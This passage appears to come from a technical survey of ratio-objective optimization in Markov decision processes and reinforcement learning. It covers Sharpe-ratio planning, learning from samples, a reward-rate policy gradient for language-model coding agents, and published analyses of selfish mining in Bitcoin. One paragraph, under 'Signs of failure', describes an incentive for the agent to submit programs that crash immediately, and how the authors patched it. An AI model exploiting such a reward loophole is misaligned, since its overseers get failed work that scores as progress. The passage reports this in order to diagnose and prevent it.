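A natural way to find y is to start with any guess, find the best policy for it, use that policy's mean as the next guess and repeat. This search can stop before it reaches the policy with the highest ratio. In the three-state example, where the final value of β is 98, the best policy for a guess of 2.17 earns 5, 2 and 2, with a mean of 2.91. The same policy is still best for a guess of 2.91, so the search stops at a Sharpe ratio of 2.11. The policy with a ratio of 9.90 has a mean of 4.67, and the penalty of 306 for being that far from the guess outweighs its advantage of 178 in the true score.

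Xia and Ma (2023), in *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, show how to search all guesses without trying each one. Suppose the best policy for guess y has a mean at distance δ from y. Any policy whose mean is closer to y has a smaller penalty but does not score higher for y, so its true score is lower. The planner can therefore rule out all other policies with means between y − δ and y + δ. It then repeats this with the middle of a remaining interval as the new guess, until no possible mean is left.

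The table shows this search for the three-state example at β = 98. All rewards lie between 0 and 9, so the means do too.

| Guess y | Rewards of the best policy | Its mean | Means covered | Its Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.50 | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | 4.33 to 4.67 | 9.90 |
| 6.83 | 7, 5, 4 | 5.36 | 5.36 to 8.31 | 4.37 |
| 8.66 | 9, 5, 4 | 6.17 | 6.17 to 9 | 2.81 |
| 5.01 | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | 4.67 to 5.36 | 9.90 |
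| 2.17 | 5, 2, 2 | 2.91 | 1.43 to 2.91 | 2.11 |
| 3.62 | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | 2.57 to 4.67 | 9.90 |
| 0.71 | 5, 0, 2 | 2.25 | 0 to 2.25 | 1.13 |

After seven guesses, the intervals cover everything from 0 to 9, so no policy has a higher true score than the one that earns 5, 5 and 4.

Xia and Ma tested the search on an inventory problem where the goal was to minimize a combination of average cost and variance. When the inventory could hold four items, the global optimum was 4.50, and there were two other local optima at 5.38 and 6.38. An earlier algorithm ended at different local optima depending on where it started, and the gap between the methods was large for larger inventories.

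### The full algorithm and its guarantee

Ma and colleagues run this search in each round of Dinkelbach's method. For each guess, they find the best policy by policy iteration, which evaluates a policy, improves its actions and repeats until the policy stops changing. Once the guesses cover every possible mean, they raise the weight on the variance to the squared Sharpe ratio of the best policy found. In the three-state example, the first round maximizes E[r²] alone and finds the policy that earns 9, 5 and 4. The second round finds the policy that earns 5, 5 and 4, and the third finds no better policy.

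They prove that the algorithm reaches the global optimum after finitely many steps, provided the designer knows the model and three assumptions hold:

- The rewards are already net of the best riskless reward, if there is one.
- Policies with zero variance get a large artificial variance instead. Otherwise, squaring would give a riskless policy that always loses money an infinitely good score.
- The best Sharpe ratio is larger in size than any negative one. Without this assumption, a policy with a ratio of −3 would beat one with a ratio of 2, because 9 is greater than 4.

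The third assumption is weaker than the usual requirement that no policy has a negative mean. If the algorithm returns a policy with a negative mean, the designer knows that the assumption failed.

In the long-run version, they also assume that every policy keeps returning to every state. The discounted version does not need this.

The algorithm solved 17 ordinary planning problems for the three-state example. A faster version, which raises the penalty on variability as soon as it finds a better ratio, solved only 9. Of those 9, 7 were in the last round, which must cover every possible mean in both versions.

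Ma and colleagues' larger tests used random processes with equal numbers of states and actions, from 3 to 100, with 30 trials at each size. The table gives the average number of planning problems solved.

| States and actions | Basic version | Faster version |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 13 |
| 10 | 144 | 93 |
| 30 | 900 | 406 |
| 100 | 7,008 | 3,140 |

The theoretical limit for 100 states is about 2 × 10⁴⁰⁰, so the algorithm does far better in practice than its worst case. Ma and colleagues call the growth almost linear in the problem size. But going from 10 states to 100 multiplies the work of the basic version by 49, and each planning problem is also larger. Growth is slower than linear only if we measure size by the number of state-action pairs, which rises a hundredfold. The tests don't cover realistic financial problems or cases where the designer has to estimate the model from data.

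### Why the best policy does not randomize

In terms of visit frequencies, the penalized objective is (1 + β)μ² − βE[r²]. It is convex because μ and E[r²] are linear in the frequencies. Like a linear objective, it has a maximum at a corner, which corresponds to a deterministic policy. *A note on maximal mean/standard deviation ratio in an undiscounted MDP* (1989) had already reached this conclusion for the long-run Sharpe ratio.

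Unlike a ratio of sums, a convex objective can have local maxima over the frequencies that are not global, so a search that moves in small steps can end at a corner that is not the best one.

The result is consistent with the advice to diversify, because randomizing between assets is different from holding several at once. Suppose two independent assets each return 0 or 2 with equal probability. Putting half the money in each gives a variance of 0.5, while picking one at random at every step gives a variance of 1. If the agent can hold both assets at once, the designer should include the mixed portfolio as an action.

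### Earlier methods

Formulas for the variance of a discounted total date back to *The variance of discounted Markov decision processes* (Sobel, 1982), which also discusses the obstacles to using them in an optimization algorithm. *Maximal mean/standard deviation ratio in an undiscounted MDP* (Sobel, 1985) maximizes the long-run Sharpe ratio for unichain processes by adding one constraint to the linear program for the long-run average and varying a parameter. One parameter is enough because, when the mean is fixed, the variance is E[r²] minus a constant, which a linear program can minimize. The designer can then repeat this for other means.

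In a unichain process, a designer who minimizes the variance for every achievable mean and keeps the best ratio must find the global optimum, although Ma and colleagues say that Sobel's approach guarantees only a local one. Huang and Kallenberg's *On Finding Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Chains* (1994) also proved that optimal policies exist for this ratio and gave a procedure for computing them, again by varying one parameter. Ma and colleagues' claim to be first is therefore limited to dynamic programming, which they prefer because the mathematical programs become too large for big problems.

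Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in small steps, can handle large problems too. Ma and colleagues report that the 2012 method by Tamar and others converges to a local optimum of the Sharpe ratio.

### Which ratios a price can handle

A ratio whose denominator is always positive can be replaced by the numerator minus a suitably chosen multiple of the denominator, whether or not the denominator is a sum. Maximizing this difference is the harder step. For the Sharpe ratio, it requires only one extra variable, y, because the variance is the minimum of E[(r − y)²] over y. The variance is subtracted, so minimizing over y also maximizes the difference, and one search can choose both y and the policy.

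The table applies this to related ratios that Ma and colleagues list, assuming that any target is fixed in advance.

| Ratio | Denominator | Needed besides the price |
|---|---|---|
| Omega ratio, per step | Average shortfall below the target | Nothing |
| Sortino ratio, per step | Root of the average squared shortfall | A guess for the mean |
| Sharpe ratio, per step | Standard deviation of the reward | A guess for the mean |
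| Sharpe ratio of the total | Standard deviation of the total | A guess for the mean total, and the total so far in the state |

The Omega ratio divides the average excess above the target by the average shortfall below it. Each step's excess and shortfall depend only on that step's reward, so the Omega ratio is a ratio of sums. The Sortino ratio doesn't penalize results above the target, because its denominator counts only those below it. Squaring the Sortino ratio makes its denominator a sum, but its numerator becomes the squared mean, μ², which is not a sum. The squared mean is the largest value of 2yμ − y² over all y, so guessing y works here too.

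The rule for excluding intervals still holds for the Sharpe ratio of the total, because the rule relies only on the formula for a wrong guess. Ma and colleagues suggest extending their algorithm to this case, though the augmented state space could be very large.

The same approach works for a denominator based on conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. Xia and Ma note that this measure, like the variance, is a minimum over one extra number. The Rachev ratio is harder because its numerator also contains a measure of this kind. The designer would have to minimize over one number while maximizing over the policy, so a single search for the largest score no longer works. Ma and colleagues name the Rachev ratio as another possible extension but do not give an algorithm for it.

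## Learning a ratio-maximizing policy from samples

Without a model of the environment, an agent has to learn from recorded runs. A common approach is to adjust the policy's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that raises the objective. Let ρ = E[N]/E[D] be the current policy's ratio, and let ∇ denote the gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes with each parameter. By the quotient rule,

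∇ρ = (∇E[N] − ρ∇E[D]) / E[D].

If we hold ρ fixed, the numerator is the gradient of E[N − ρD]. Dividing by E[D], which is positive, changes the size of the step but not its direction. The agent can therefore use an ordinary learning algorithm with a reward of n − ρd at each step, as long as it keeps re-estimating ρ as its policy changes.

Suppose the job-seeking agent accepts every type 1 job and each type 2 job with probability q. At q = 0.5, it expects 5.75 in pay and 3.75 hours per cycle, so ρ is 1.533. Both totals increase by 1.5 per unit of q, so the gradient of ρ is (1.5 − 1.533 · 1.5)/3.75 = −0.21, and the agent should accept fewer type 2 jobs. The priced reward for a type 2 job is 3 − 3 · 1.533 = −1.6, which leads to the same choice.

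If the estimate of ρ is too high, the penalty on each unit of D is too large, and the agent drifts toward shorter runs. An estimate that is too low has the opposite effect.

### Dividing each run by its own length

A common mistake is to use each run's N/D as its reward, which maximizes the expected ratio, E[N/D]. With one cycle per run, the job-seeking agent's expected ratio is 1 + 0.375q, so it would learn to accept more type 2 jobs, whereas following the correct gradient would lead it to accept fewer.

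The same mistake can occur when estimating ρ. Suppose type 2 jobs pay 4 instead of 3. The agent should still decline them, because accepting both types earns 1.556 an hour and accepting only type 1 earns 1.667. A designer who correctly uses the reward n − ρd, but estimates ρ by averaging the hourly pay of each cycle, gets 1 + 0.5q. This estimate makes a type 2 job look worth taking at q = 0, where it is 1.0, but not at q = 1, where it is 1.5. The agent either alternates between the two policies or settles at q = 2/3, where it earns 1.583 an hour.

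### The bias of a ratio estimated from a few runs

Even the correct estimate, total N divided by total D, is biased when it comes from a small number of runs. Let N̄ and D̄ be the averages over m independent runs. The error is

N̄/D̄ − ρ = (N̄ − ρD̄)/D̄.

The numerator on the right averages zero, but it is usually correlated with the denominator. Expanding 1/D̄ around 1/E[D] gives

bias ≈ −cov(N − ρD, D) / (m · E[D]²).

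The bias therefore shrinks as 1/m, faster than the random error, which shrinks as 1/√m. For the agent that accepts only type 1 jobs at the original pay, the bias is about −0.37/m and the standard error is about 0.56/√m. With 100 cycles, these are −0.004 and 0.056, so the bias hardly matters.

The bias matters when a designer averages the estimates from many small batches, because averaging reduces the random error but not the bias, as an earlier section showed for short runs. The remedy is again to add up N and D across batches and divide once.

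To give old data less weight as the policy changes, the designer can shrink both totals by the same factor before adding each new batch. Suttle and colleagues similarly keep separate running averages of the numerator and denominator in their work on the Omega ratio.

### Updating the price at every step

Algorithms for long-run average rewards, where every d is 1, need only small changes to handle ratios. *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2026) describes a typical one. An actor-critic algorithm learns a policy (the actor) together with an estimate v(s) of each state's bias (the critic). For a ratio, each step from state s to state s′ would lead to four updates:

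1. Move the price: ρ ← ρ + c(n − ρd).
2. Compute the surprise, e = n − ρd + v(s′) − v(s).
3. Move v(s) by a small multiple of e.
4. If e is positive, make the chosen action more likely in s. If it is negative, make it less likely.

The first update stops moving ρ on average when E[n] = ρE[d], so that ρ equals the ratio of expectations, E[n]/E[d]. With the update c(n/d − ρ), ρ would instead settle at the average of the per-step ratios, E[n/d].

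Suttle and colleagues use two critics, one for n and one for d, and combine their temporal-difference errors using the current ratio ρ. This takes more computation, but neither critic has to relearn its values when only ρ changes, whereas a single critic trained on n − ρd would be left with values for the old ρ.

In 2021, Suttle and colleagues introduced two algorithms for the ratio of long-run average reward to long-run average cost, an actor-critic and a form of Q-learning. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state and picks the action with the highest value. *Relative value iteration* (RVI) Q-learning adapts this to long-run averages. According to *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024), its only key difference from the discounted version is that it subtracts an estimate of the best achievable reward rate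 from each reward.

The Q-learning algorithm of Suttle and colleagues updates the values quickly and the ratio estimate ρ slowly. Because ρ barely changes while the values settle, they come to describe the best policy at roughly the current ρ, much as they would after a round of Dinkelbach's method. An actor-critic has to update ρ quickly instead, because ρ describes the current policy, which changes slowly.

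Suttle and colleagues prove that their Q-learning algorithm converges to the best ratio with probability 1 if it stores a separate value for every state and action. They also prove that the actor-critic converges when the critic is a weighted sum of fixed features. The later algorithm for the Omega ratio has a similar guarantee, but because of its critics' approximation errors, it may only get near a point where the gradient is zero. Such a point is the global optimum only under the one-to-one condition described earlier.

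None of these guarantees covers a large neural network. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* warns that RVI Q-learning may lose its convergence guarantee when an approximation replaces the table of values, and that this problem is harder to handle in Q-learning than in actor-critic methods.

### Solving a short sequence of ordinary tasks

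*Optimal Nudging* instead keeps the penalty per unit of the denominator fixed until the agent has solved the whole task with that penalty. Any learning algorithm for cumulative rewards can solve this fixed-penalty task, and the designer has fewer settings to tune because the penalty doesn't need a step size. When the penalty changes, the agent can also keep its learned values instead of starting over.

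The method assumes that the process is unichain and that every policy keeps returning to the same state, which in the job example is the searching state. Visits to this state divide the endless process into runs.

The method can also stop early. Suppose the same policy is best at two values of λ, with a positive score at the lower value and a negative score at the higher one. Since F is convex, that policy is also best at every value in between, including λ*. In the job example, accepting only type 1 jobs is best at both λ = 1.25 and λ = 1.875, with scores of 1.25 and −0.625. The search can end after these two tasks, and the best ratio is that policy's ratio, 5/3. Bisection can use the same check.

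This approach requires the agent to solve each task well before the search changes λ. If the agent fails at one of the tasks, the sign of its score may be wrong, and the search may discard the interval that contains λ*. In the experiments in *Optimal Nudging*, the approach performed at least as well as the best of the usual algorithms, even without fine-tuning.

### Learning from single choices with random durations

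*Continuous Time Associative Bandit Problems* (György, Kocsis and colleagues, 2007) studies a simpler problem in which actions do not affect later situations. Its example is a computer center with one supercomputer. Tasks arrive one at a time, and the center knows something about each task before it chooses an algorithm to run. Income and running time are random. It may be best to drop a task that looks too difficult.

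The learner keeps the average reward and average duration of each action in each situation. It scores each action by its average reward minus λ times its average duration, plus an exploration bonus that is larger for actions it has seldom tried, and chooses the action with the highest score.

To estimate λ, the learner goes through every policy, or way of assigning an action to each situation. It calculates each policy's ratio from the past choices that match that policy, subtracts a margin for uncertainty, and uses the highest result. With high probability, this is an underestimate of λ, so the learner does not reject slow actions before it has enough data on them.

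György and colleagues measure regret, the reward the best policy would have earned in the same time minus the reward actually earned. They prove that the expected regret grows only logarithmically with the number of decisions. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The search is difficult because there can be so many policies. With 10 actions, there are 10,000 policies for 4 situations and 10 billion for 10. Without the margin for uncertainty, Dinkelbach's method could find the highest ratio by choosing an action for each situation separately. The margin prevents this because it depends on how often past choices agreed with the whole policy.

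### Estimating the price from stored attempts

A language model that writes and runs programs has too many possible actions to enumerate, and running the programs takes time, so measuring the current policy's ratio again after every update would be slow. *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) proposes an algorithm, RPG, that estimates this ratio from stored attempts instead.

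The algorithm's target for ρ, the penalty per unit of duration, is the ratio achieved by the greedy policy. This policy always takes the action with the highest r − ρδ at the current ρ, where r is the action's score and δ is its duration. Dinkelbach's method would choose the same value for its next ρ. The algorithm then gives the agent a reward of r − ρδ for each action and trains it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that limits how far one update can change the policy.

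Tian and Yang prove that the estimate of the greedy policy's ratio can be somewhat wrong. Suppose it is always within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. Then the price ends up between

(1 − Rε/(1 + ε)) · λ* and (1 + ε) · λ*,

where R is the longest possible duration divided by the shortest. If ε is zero, the price reaches λ* exactly after finitely many rounds.

The lower limit is useful only when durations are similar. With estimates within 10 percent, λ ends up between 0.82 and 1.10 times λ* when R = 2, but the lower limit falls to zero when R = 11. For most tasks in the trials with a language model, a program could take from 0.1 to 600 seconds, and the time limit was longer for the rest, so R could be 6,000 or more. Even at 6,000, a lower limit above zero would require estimates within about 0.02 percent.

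A second result uses the natural gradient. An ordinary gradient step changes an action's score in proportion to the action's current probability, so the score of a good action that the agent rarely takes rises slowly. The natural gradient removes this probability factor. Tian and Yang prove that, with natural gradient steps and exact estimates of the greedy ratio, the average price approaches λ* with an error of order k^(−1/R) after k updates. For R = 10, halving that bound takes about a thousand times as many updates.

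Both results apply to the same simple setting as György's algorithm, where actions do not affect later situations, and both assume nonnegative rewards. They describe average behavior and don't account for the randomness of finite samples.

### Tests on simulated choices

Tian and Yang first compared their method with György's on simulated problems, each with 30,000 decisions and 100 random seeds. Rewards and durations were independent in some problems and correlated in others. They included several actions to mislead a learner that maximizes reward. One gave an average reward of 0.90 but took 3 units of time, while the best action in the same situation gave 0.50 and took 1.

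Another situation would mislead a learner that picks the action with the highest individual ratio of reward to time. A slow action yields a reward of 1.80 in 2 units of time, and a fast one yields 1.00 in 1 unit. The fast action has the higher ratio (1.00, compared with 0.90), but the slow one is better whenever time is worth less than 0.8 per unit, as it was in all of these problems. If time is worth 0.5 per unit, for example, the slow action is worth 0.80 after subtracting the value of its time, and the fast one is worth 0.50.

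RPG's regret was similar to or lower than that of György's method. Ordinary gradient steps did consistently worse than natural gradient steps. György's method failed with the constants from its proof, which were too large, but worked after tuning. Problems with 8 to 64 situations and 70 to 160 actions had too many policies to enumerate, so Tian and Yang gave György's method a random sample of 2,048 to choose from. These larger tests therefore compare RPG with a weakened version of György's method.

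### Trials with a language model

The main trials used Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on the 22 tasks of MLE-Bench Lite, which come from machine learning competitions. The model wrote a program that trained a predictor, and received the program's score and running time. The model was then given high-ranking programs from earlier attempts to improve. The baseline was the same model trained on the score alone.

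Tian and Yang ran each task three times and dropped the largest and smallest improvements. Over the remaining 20 tasks, RPG's mean score was 19.2 percent better on average after the same total running time, though it did not necessarily improve on all 20.

In one task, the model had to identify who wrote each horror story. The baseline's program trained 1,200 decision trees in 13 seconds and had an error (log loss) of 0.727. RPG's program used a simpler method, took 5 seconds and had an error of 0.469.

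The trial does not isolate the effect of training on the priced reward, because RPG also used the price to choose which earlier programs the model should improve, while the baseline chose them by score alone. Some of the gain may come from starting with faster programs. The MLE-Bench trial also did not include an agent with a fixed charge per second, so it does not show whether estimating the price works better than setting it once by hand.

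The measure also differs from the training objective. A reward rate counts the score of every program, so ten programs that score 0.8 in 5 seconds each have a much higher rate than one that scores 0.9 in 50 seconds. Someone who wants a single good predictor would prefer the one that scores 0.9. Tian and Yang also plot total reward against total time, which fits the objective better, and RPG does better there too. But the running time excludes the time the model takes to write the programs, which can matter when a program runs for only 5 seconds.

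The second trial used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. Qwen3.5-4B proposed changes to the training program, and a larger model, GPT 5.6 Terra, wrote the code. At the end of the time budget, RPG's margin below 3.28 was 85.7 percent larger than the baseline's, but the baseline's margin was small, so the absolute difference was also small. If the baseline had reached 3.270, for example, RPG would have reached about 3.261.

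The baseline in this trial already penalized time, at a fixed rate of 20,000 seconds per unit of loss. The result therefore compares two ways of penalizing time, which also differ in their bonuses for reaching the target. It is weaker evidence than the MLE-Bench result because it rests on only two repetitions of 10 training steps each.

### Signs of failure

If ρ keeps oscillating, it is probably changing faster than the policy or the critic can follow. The agent adapts to a high ρ just as ρ falls, then to a low ρ just as it rises. Pooling more runs or using a smaller step size for ρ in Q-learning usually helps. In an actor-critic, the policy's step size should be smaller instead. Holding ρ fixed until the policy settles is slower but makes the cause easier to find. If the oscillation continues, the estimate may be averaging the ratios of individual runs.

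A collapse to very short runs can mean that ρ is too high, so that every further step looks like a loss, or that the agent has found a way to end a run with little penalty. Tian and Yang noticed that if a program that crashes gets a score of 0, its reward (the score minus ρδ) is −ρδ, which is highest when the program crashes immediately. A genuine attempt still does better if it scores more than ρδ, so they overstate the problem when they say that such a program would beat every genuine attempt. But they deliberately set ρ high, at the 95th percentile of 1,000 simulated ratios, so a typical genuine attempt could easily get a negative reward. To fix the problem, they gave each failed program a score of −10 and counted the full time limit as its running time.

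Volume can fall even when the ratio has really improved. The job-seeking agent, for example, earns less per cycle once it declines type 2 jobs. But if the agent's output per calendar day falls while its measured ratio rises, D probably omits some of the time the agent uses, and the counts need one of the guards described earlier.

A useful log for each batch includes:

- the totals of N and D, the number of runs, and the ratio of the totals,
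- the average of the runs' individual ratios, which shows how much the answer depends on the kind of average,
- the price used in training and the current policy's ratio on fresh runs, since a lasting gap means that the price is out of date,
- the shortest, median and longest runs, with the share that failed or reached the time limit,
- the change in N and D since the last batch, to show whether the ratio rose because the agent achieved more or because it attempted less,
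- output per day or per task offered, measured by something the agent cannot influence.

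## A worked case: the largest share of Bitcoin rewards a miner can take

Bitcoin records payments in a chain of blocks. Miners use computers to search for the solution to a puzzle, and whoever finds one may add the next block and collect a reward. If the chain splits into two branches, the network keeps the longer one, and the blocks on the other earn nothing. Miners are supposed to publish every block immediately. In selfish mining, a miner keeps new blocks secret, so the others waste work on a branch that becomes worthless when the selfish miner publishes a longer one.

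Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015), in *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, calculate the largest share of accepted blocks that a miner can get this way. N is the number of the miner's accepted blocks, and D is the total number of accepted blocks. The miner can influence D because discarded blocks do not count.

Suppose a miner has 35 percent of the computing power. If it follows the rules, the network accepts all of the next 1,000 blocks, and 350 of them are the miner's. If it instead uses a simple selfish strategy published earlier by Eyal and Sirer, and always loses ties between equally long branches, the network discards on average about 74 of the miner's blocks and 174 of the others'. The miner then has 276 of 752 accepted blocks, a share of 0.367. N has fallen, but D has fallen by a larger proportion, so the share has risen.

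### States and actions

In the model, an attacker has a fraction α of the computing power, and everyone else follows the rules. Each step is the discovery of one block, which belongs to the attacker with probability α. If two branches are equally long, the other miners keep working on the one they received first. The parameter γ is the fraction of their computing power that receives the attacker's branch first.

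The state has three parts. The first two are the length a of the attacker's branch and the length h of the public branch, both counted from where they split. The third records whether the attacker can force a tie or has already done so. The state leaves out all earlier blocks, because early counts do not affect a long-run ratio. At each step, the attacker chooses one of four actions.

| Action | What the attacker does | Effect on N and D |
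|---|---|---|
| Adopt | Gives up its own branch and accepts the public one | Adds h to D |
| Override | Publishes h + 1 blocks, which requires a > h | Adds h + 1 to both |
| Match | Publishes h blocks as soon as the others publish their latest one, which creates a tie | Adds h to both if another miner finds the next block and builds on the attacker's branch |
| Wait | Publishes nothing and keeps mining | Adds nothing, unless a tie is under way |

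For example, if the attacker has two secret blocks and the others have just published one, overriding adds 2 to both totals and removes the others' block from the chain.

Sapirshtein and colleagues rule out strategies that wait forever. Since the attacker has less than half of the computing power, the public branch eventually overtakes the attacker's, and the attacker must at some point adopt the public branch and start again. Because the process keeps returning to its start, the attacker's long-run share is the same in every run and equals the ratio of expectations.

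### Searching for the best share

We can therefore find the attacker's largest share by maximizing N minus a suitable multiple of D. Sapirshtein and colleagues do this by giving a reward of 1 − ρ for each of the attacker's accepted blocks and −ρ for each of the others'. The total is N − ρD, so ρ plays the role of λ in the earlier sections. The best average reward is zero when ρ equals the largest share the attacker can take.

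For the miner with 35 percent of the computing power, a candidate share of 0.36 gives honest mining an average reward of −0.01 per step and the simple selfish strategy about 0.005, so the best share must be above 0.36. The algorithm finds the best share by bisection, starting with the interval from 0 to 1. For an allowed error ε of 0.00001, this takes 20 halvings.

The attacker must publish at least one block of its own for every block it displaces, so the average denominator is at least half a block per step. An error in the average reward therefore leads to an error in the share at most twice as large.

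The two branches can grow without limit, so the state space is infinite. Sapirshtein and colleagues replace this infinite problem with two finite ones, in which the attacker must adopt once either branch reaches T blocks. The first gives the attacker no compensation for this, so its best share can't be higher than the true one. The second gives the attacker more than it could have earned by continuing, so its best share is an upper bound on the true one. The gap between the two values shrinks to zero as T grows. With T = 95, there are fewer than 28,000 states.

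The two bounds nearly agree for most values of α. They are far apart when α is close to one half, because long secret branches are then common. At α = 0.475 and γ = 0, the best strategy found earns a share of 0.802, while the upper bound is 0.905. That bound is no tighter than the limit α/(1 − α), which assumes that each of the attacker's blocks displaces one block from another miner.

### What the best strategy earns

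The table gives the attacker's long-run share when it always loses ties (γ = 0).

| Share of computing power | Simple selfish strategy | Best strategy found | Simple limit α/(1 − α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.337 | 0.500 |
| 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.371 | 0.538 |
| 0.400 | 0.484 | 0.489 | 0.667 |
| 0.450 | 0.652 | 0.669 | 0.818 |
| 0.475 | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.905 |

The best strategy gains a little over the simple one because the miner gives up on its own branch later. Under the simple strategy, the miner adopts the public branch as soon as that branch is longer than its own. Under the best strategy, a miner with 35 percent of the computing power keeps going when it has one block and the others have two, but gives up when they have three. If it has four blocks, it gives up only when the others have seven.

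How much computing power a miner needs to gain by deviating depends on γ, the fraction of the others' computing power that the attacker's branch reaches first in a tie. If the attacker always loses ties (γ = 0), the simple strategy starts to increase the miner's share of rewards at one third of the total computing power. The best strategy does so at slightly less than one third, since a miner with exactly one third gets a share of 0.337. The threshold is 0.25 when γ = 0.5, and a miner of any size can gain when γ = 1.

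Eyal and Sirer suggested that miners choose at random between equally long branches. This limits attackers with very good connections, but Sapirshtein and colleagues find that at γ = ½ it lowers the threshold from 0.25 to 0.2321. The attacker can create a tie even without a block ready in advance, which gives it more chances to catch up. Bitcoin does not currently use this rule, so the 0.2321 threshold does not apply to it.

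The model also assumes that each block reaches every miner before anyone finds the next. With delays, branches sometimes form by accident, and an honest miner may have a branch of k − 1 blocks against a rival branch of k. If it gives up its branch, it loses k − 1 blocks, but its chance of catching up does not shrink to zero as k grows. For large enough k, it does better to keep mining on its own branch, so a miner of any size can gain by breaking the rules. Such long accidental branches are rare, and Sapirshtein and colleagues leave open how much a miner could gain.

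### Replacing the ratio with random termination

In *Efficient MDP Analysis for Selfish-Mining in Blockchains* (2020), Bar-Zur, Eyal and Tamar solve one planning problem instead of a series. They choose a large number H and let the process end with probability 1/H after each accepted block. The attacker receives 1/H for each of its own blocks accepted before the process ends.

The expected number of accepted blocks is then close to H under every strategy. As the second section showed, a ratio of expectations can be written as a sum when E[D] is the same for every policy. Wasting blocks no longer reduces the denominator, because the process runs longer. With H = 1,000,000, the process lasts about 1 million discoveries under honest mining and about 1.33 million under the simple selfish strategy. The miner with 35 percent of the computing power can expect about 350,000 accepted blocks in the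 first case and 367,000 in the second.

Bar-Zur and colleagues prove that the error is at most proportional to 1/H. The constant of proportionality is unknown, so the designer can't set the size of the error in advance, unlike in the earlier method. The approximation can make them miss a better strategy, but it does not inflate the share they report, because they calculate the final strategy's share in the original process.

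Their shares match the earlier ones to five decimal places for miners with up to 40 percent of the computing power. For larger miners, they are slightly higher (0.80184 instead of 0.80172 at α = 0.475), because the older code sometimes stopped too early. This agreement is better evidence than the simulations by Sapirshtein and colleagues, who report a match to within 0.000001 after 10 million blocks, although chance alone should cause differences of around 0.0001 in a single simulation of that length.

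The new method had to solve about a tenth as many systems of linear equations as an improved version of the old one. The improved version still used binary search. Replacing that with Dinkelbach's method, which usually needs far fewer rounds, would probably narrow the gap.

Bar-Zur and colleagues also applied their method to Ethereum, which at the time used the same kind of puzzle as Bitcoin but paid partial rewards for some discarded blocks. They lowered the estimated threshold from about 0.26 to 0.2468. The gain at the threshold is tiny. A miner with 0.2468 of the computing power gets a reward ratio of 0.246807, and one with 0.25 gets 0.2507.

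### Blockchains where mining is cheap

Some blockchains choose who adds the next block based on miners' coins or disk space instead of their computing power. Trying to extend a block then takes very little computation, so an attacker can work on many secret branches at once. *Fully Automated Selfish Mining Analysis in Efficient Proof Systems Blockchains* (Chatterjee, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024) analyzes attacks that grow at most f branches from each of the last d public blocks.

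They use the same rewards and binary search as Sapirshtein and colleagues, with the trial share written as β. But because the attacker can replace several recent blocks at once, they count a block in the totals only when it is more than d blocks deep, where this attack can no longer remove it.

For any chosen ε, the algorithm returns a strategy and a share that are both within ε of the best possible in the model. The model limits the length of each secret branch (to four blocks in the experiments) and does not let these branches split further. A real attacker could also use strategies outside the model, so the result is a guaranteed lower bound on what an attacker can get and doesn't show that a blockchain is safe.

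With 30 percent of the resources, an attacker who grew two branches from each of the last four blocks received a share of at least 0.5, which is at least 0.2 higher than the share from honest mining. It was also at least 0.2 higher than the share from an attack that grows a single branching tree. The calculation took almost 22 hours, compared with 4 seconds for one branch from the latest block, because the number of states grows exponentially with d, the number of recent blocks the attacker branches from.

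### Share of blocks or income per hour

Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2018) object in *On Profitability of Selfish Mining* that a miner's profit depends on income per unit of time, not on its share of accepted blocks. A miner runs its machines at full power whether it mines honestly or selfishly, so its hourly costs are the same and only its hourly income matters. The table applies their formulas to the miner with 35 percent of the computing power, using the simple selfish strategy with γ = 0, over 1,000 ten-minute intervals, or about a week.

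| | Honest mining | Selfish, before difficulty adjusts | Selfish, after difficulty adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks found by everyone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,330 |
| Accepted blocks | 1,000 | 752 | 1,000 |
| The miner's accepted blocks | 350 | 276 | 367 |
| The miner's share | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.367 |

At first, selfish mining raises the miner's share but lowers its income by 21 percent. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco prove that no strategy earns more than honest mining at this stage. The miner's computing power alone determines how fast it finds blocks, and honest mining gets all of those blocks accepted, so no other strategy can get more accepted.

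This changes when Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle, which it does after every 2,016 accepted blocks to bring the rate back to one accepted block every ten minutes. In the example, selfish mining has slowed the chain, so 2,016 blocks take about 19 days instead of 14. Bitcoin then makes the puzzle easier, and all miners find blocks 1.33 times as fast. From then on, the number of accepted blocks per hour is back to normal, so a larger share means a larger income.

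The miner loses the equivalent of about 200 block rewards in the first 19 days and then gains about 2.4 a day, so it breaks even after about 103 days. This time depends on the miner's size and connections. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco calculate about 24 days for a miner with 43 percent of the computing power and γ = ½, but almost two years for one with 1 percent and γ = 0.99.

The objection is correct about the period before the adjustment, but the long-run results still hold. For the simple strategy, income after the adjustment gives the same threshold as the share of blocks. The charge that earlier work gave no proper justification for using the share is too harsh, since Sapirshtein and colleagues had noted the effect of the adjustment in a footnote. However, the share doesn't show how long the miner must wait to earn more than by mining honestly. A miner who plans to stop within 103 days,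 or expects the others to respond before then, would earn more by mining honestly.

Grunspan and Pérez-Marco propose removing the incentive by also counting discarded blocks in the difficulty adjustment. In the example, the adjustment would count all 1,000 blocks found, so the difficulty would not fall and the selfish miner's income would stay at 276. This replaces a denominator that the miner can shrink with one that it can't. The proposal relies on miners recording the discarded blocks, and an attacker could still harm other miners at its own expense.

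The share is still the right measure for someone judging how fairly a blockchain distributes rewards. Chatterjee and colleagues choose it because whatever share the attacker gains, honest miners lose. In their example, an attacker can have 4 of 6 accepted blocks or 3 of 3. The second outcome is less fair, but an attacker paid per block would prefer the first if both took the same time.

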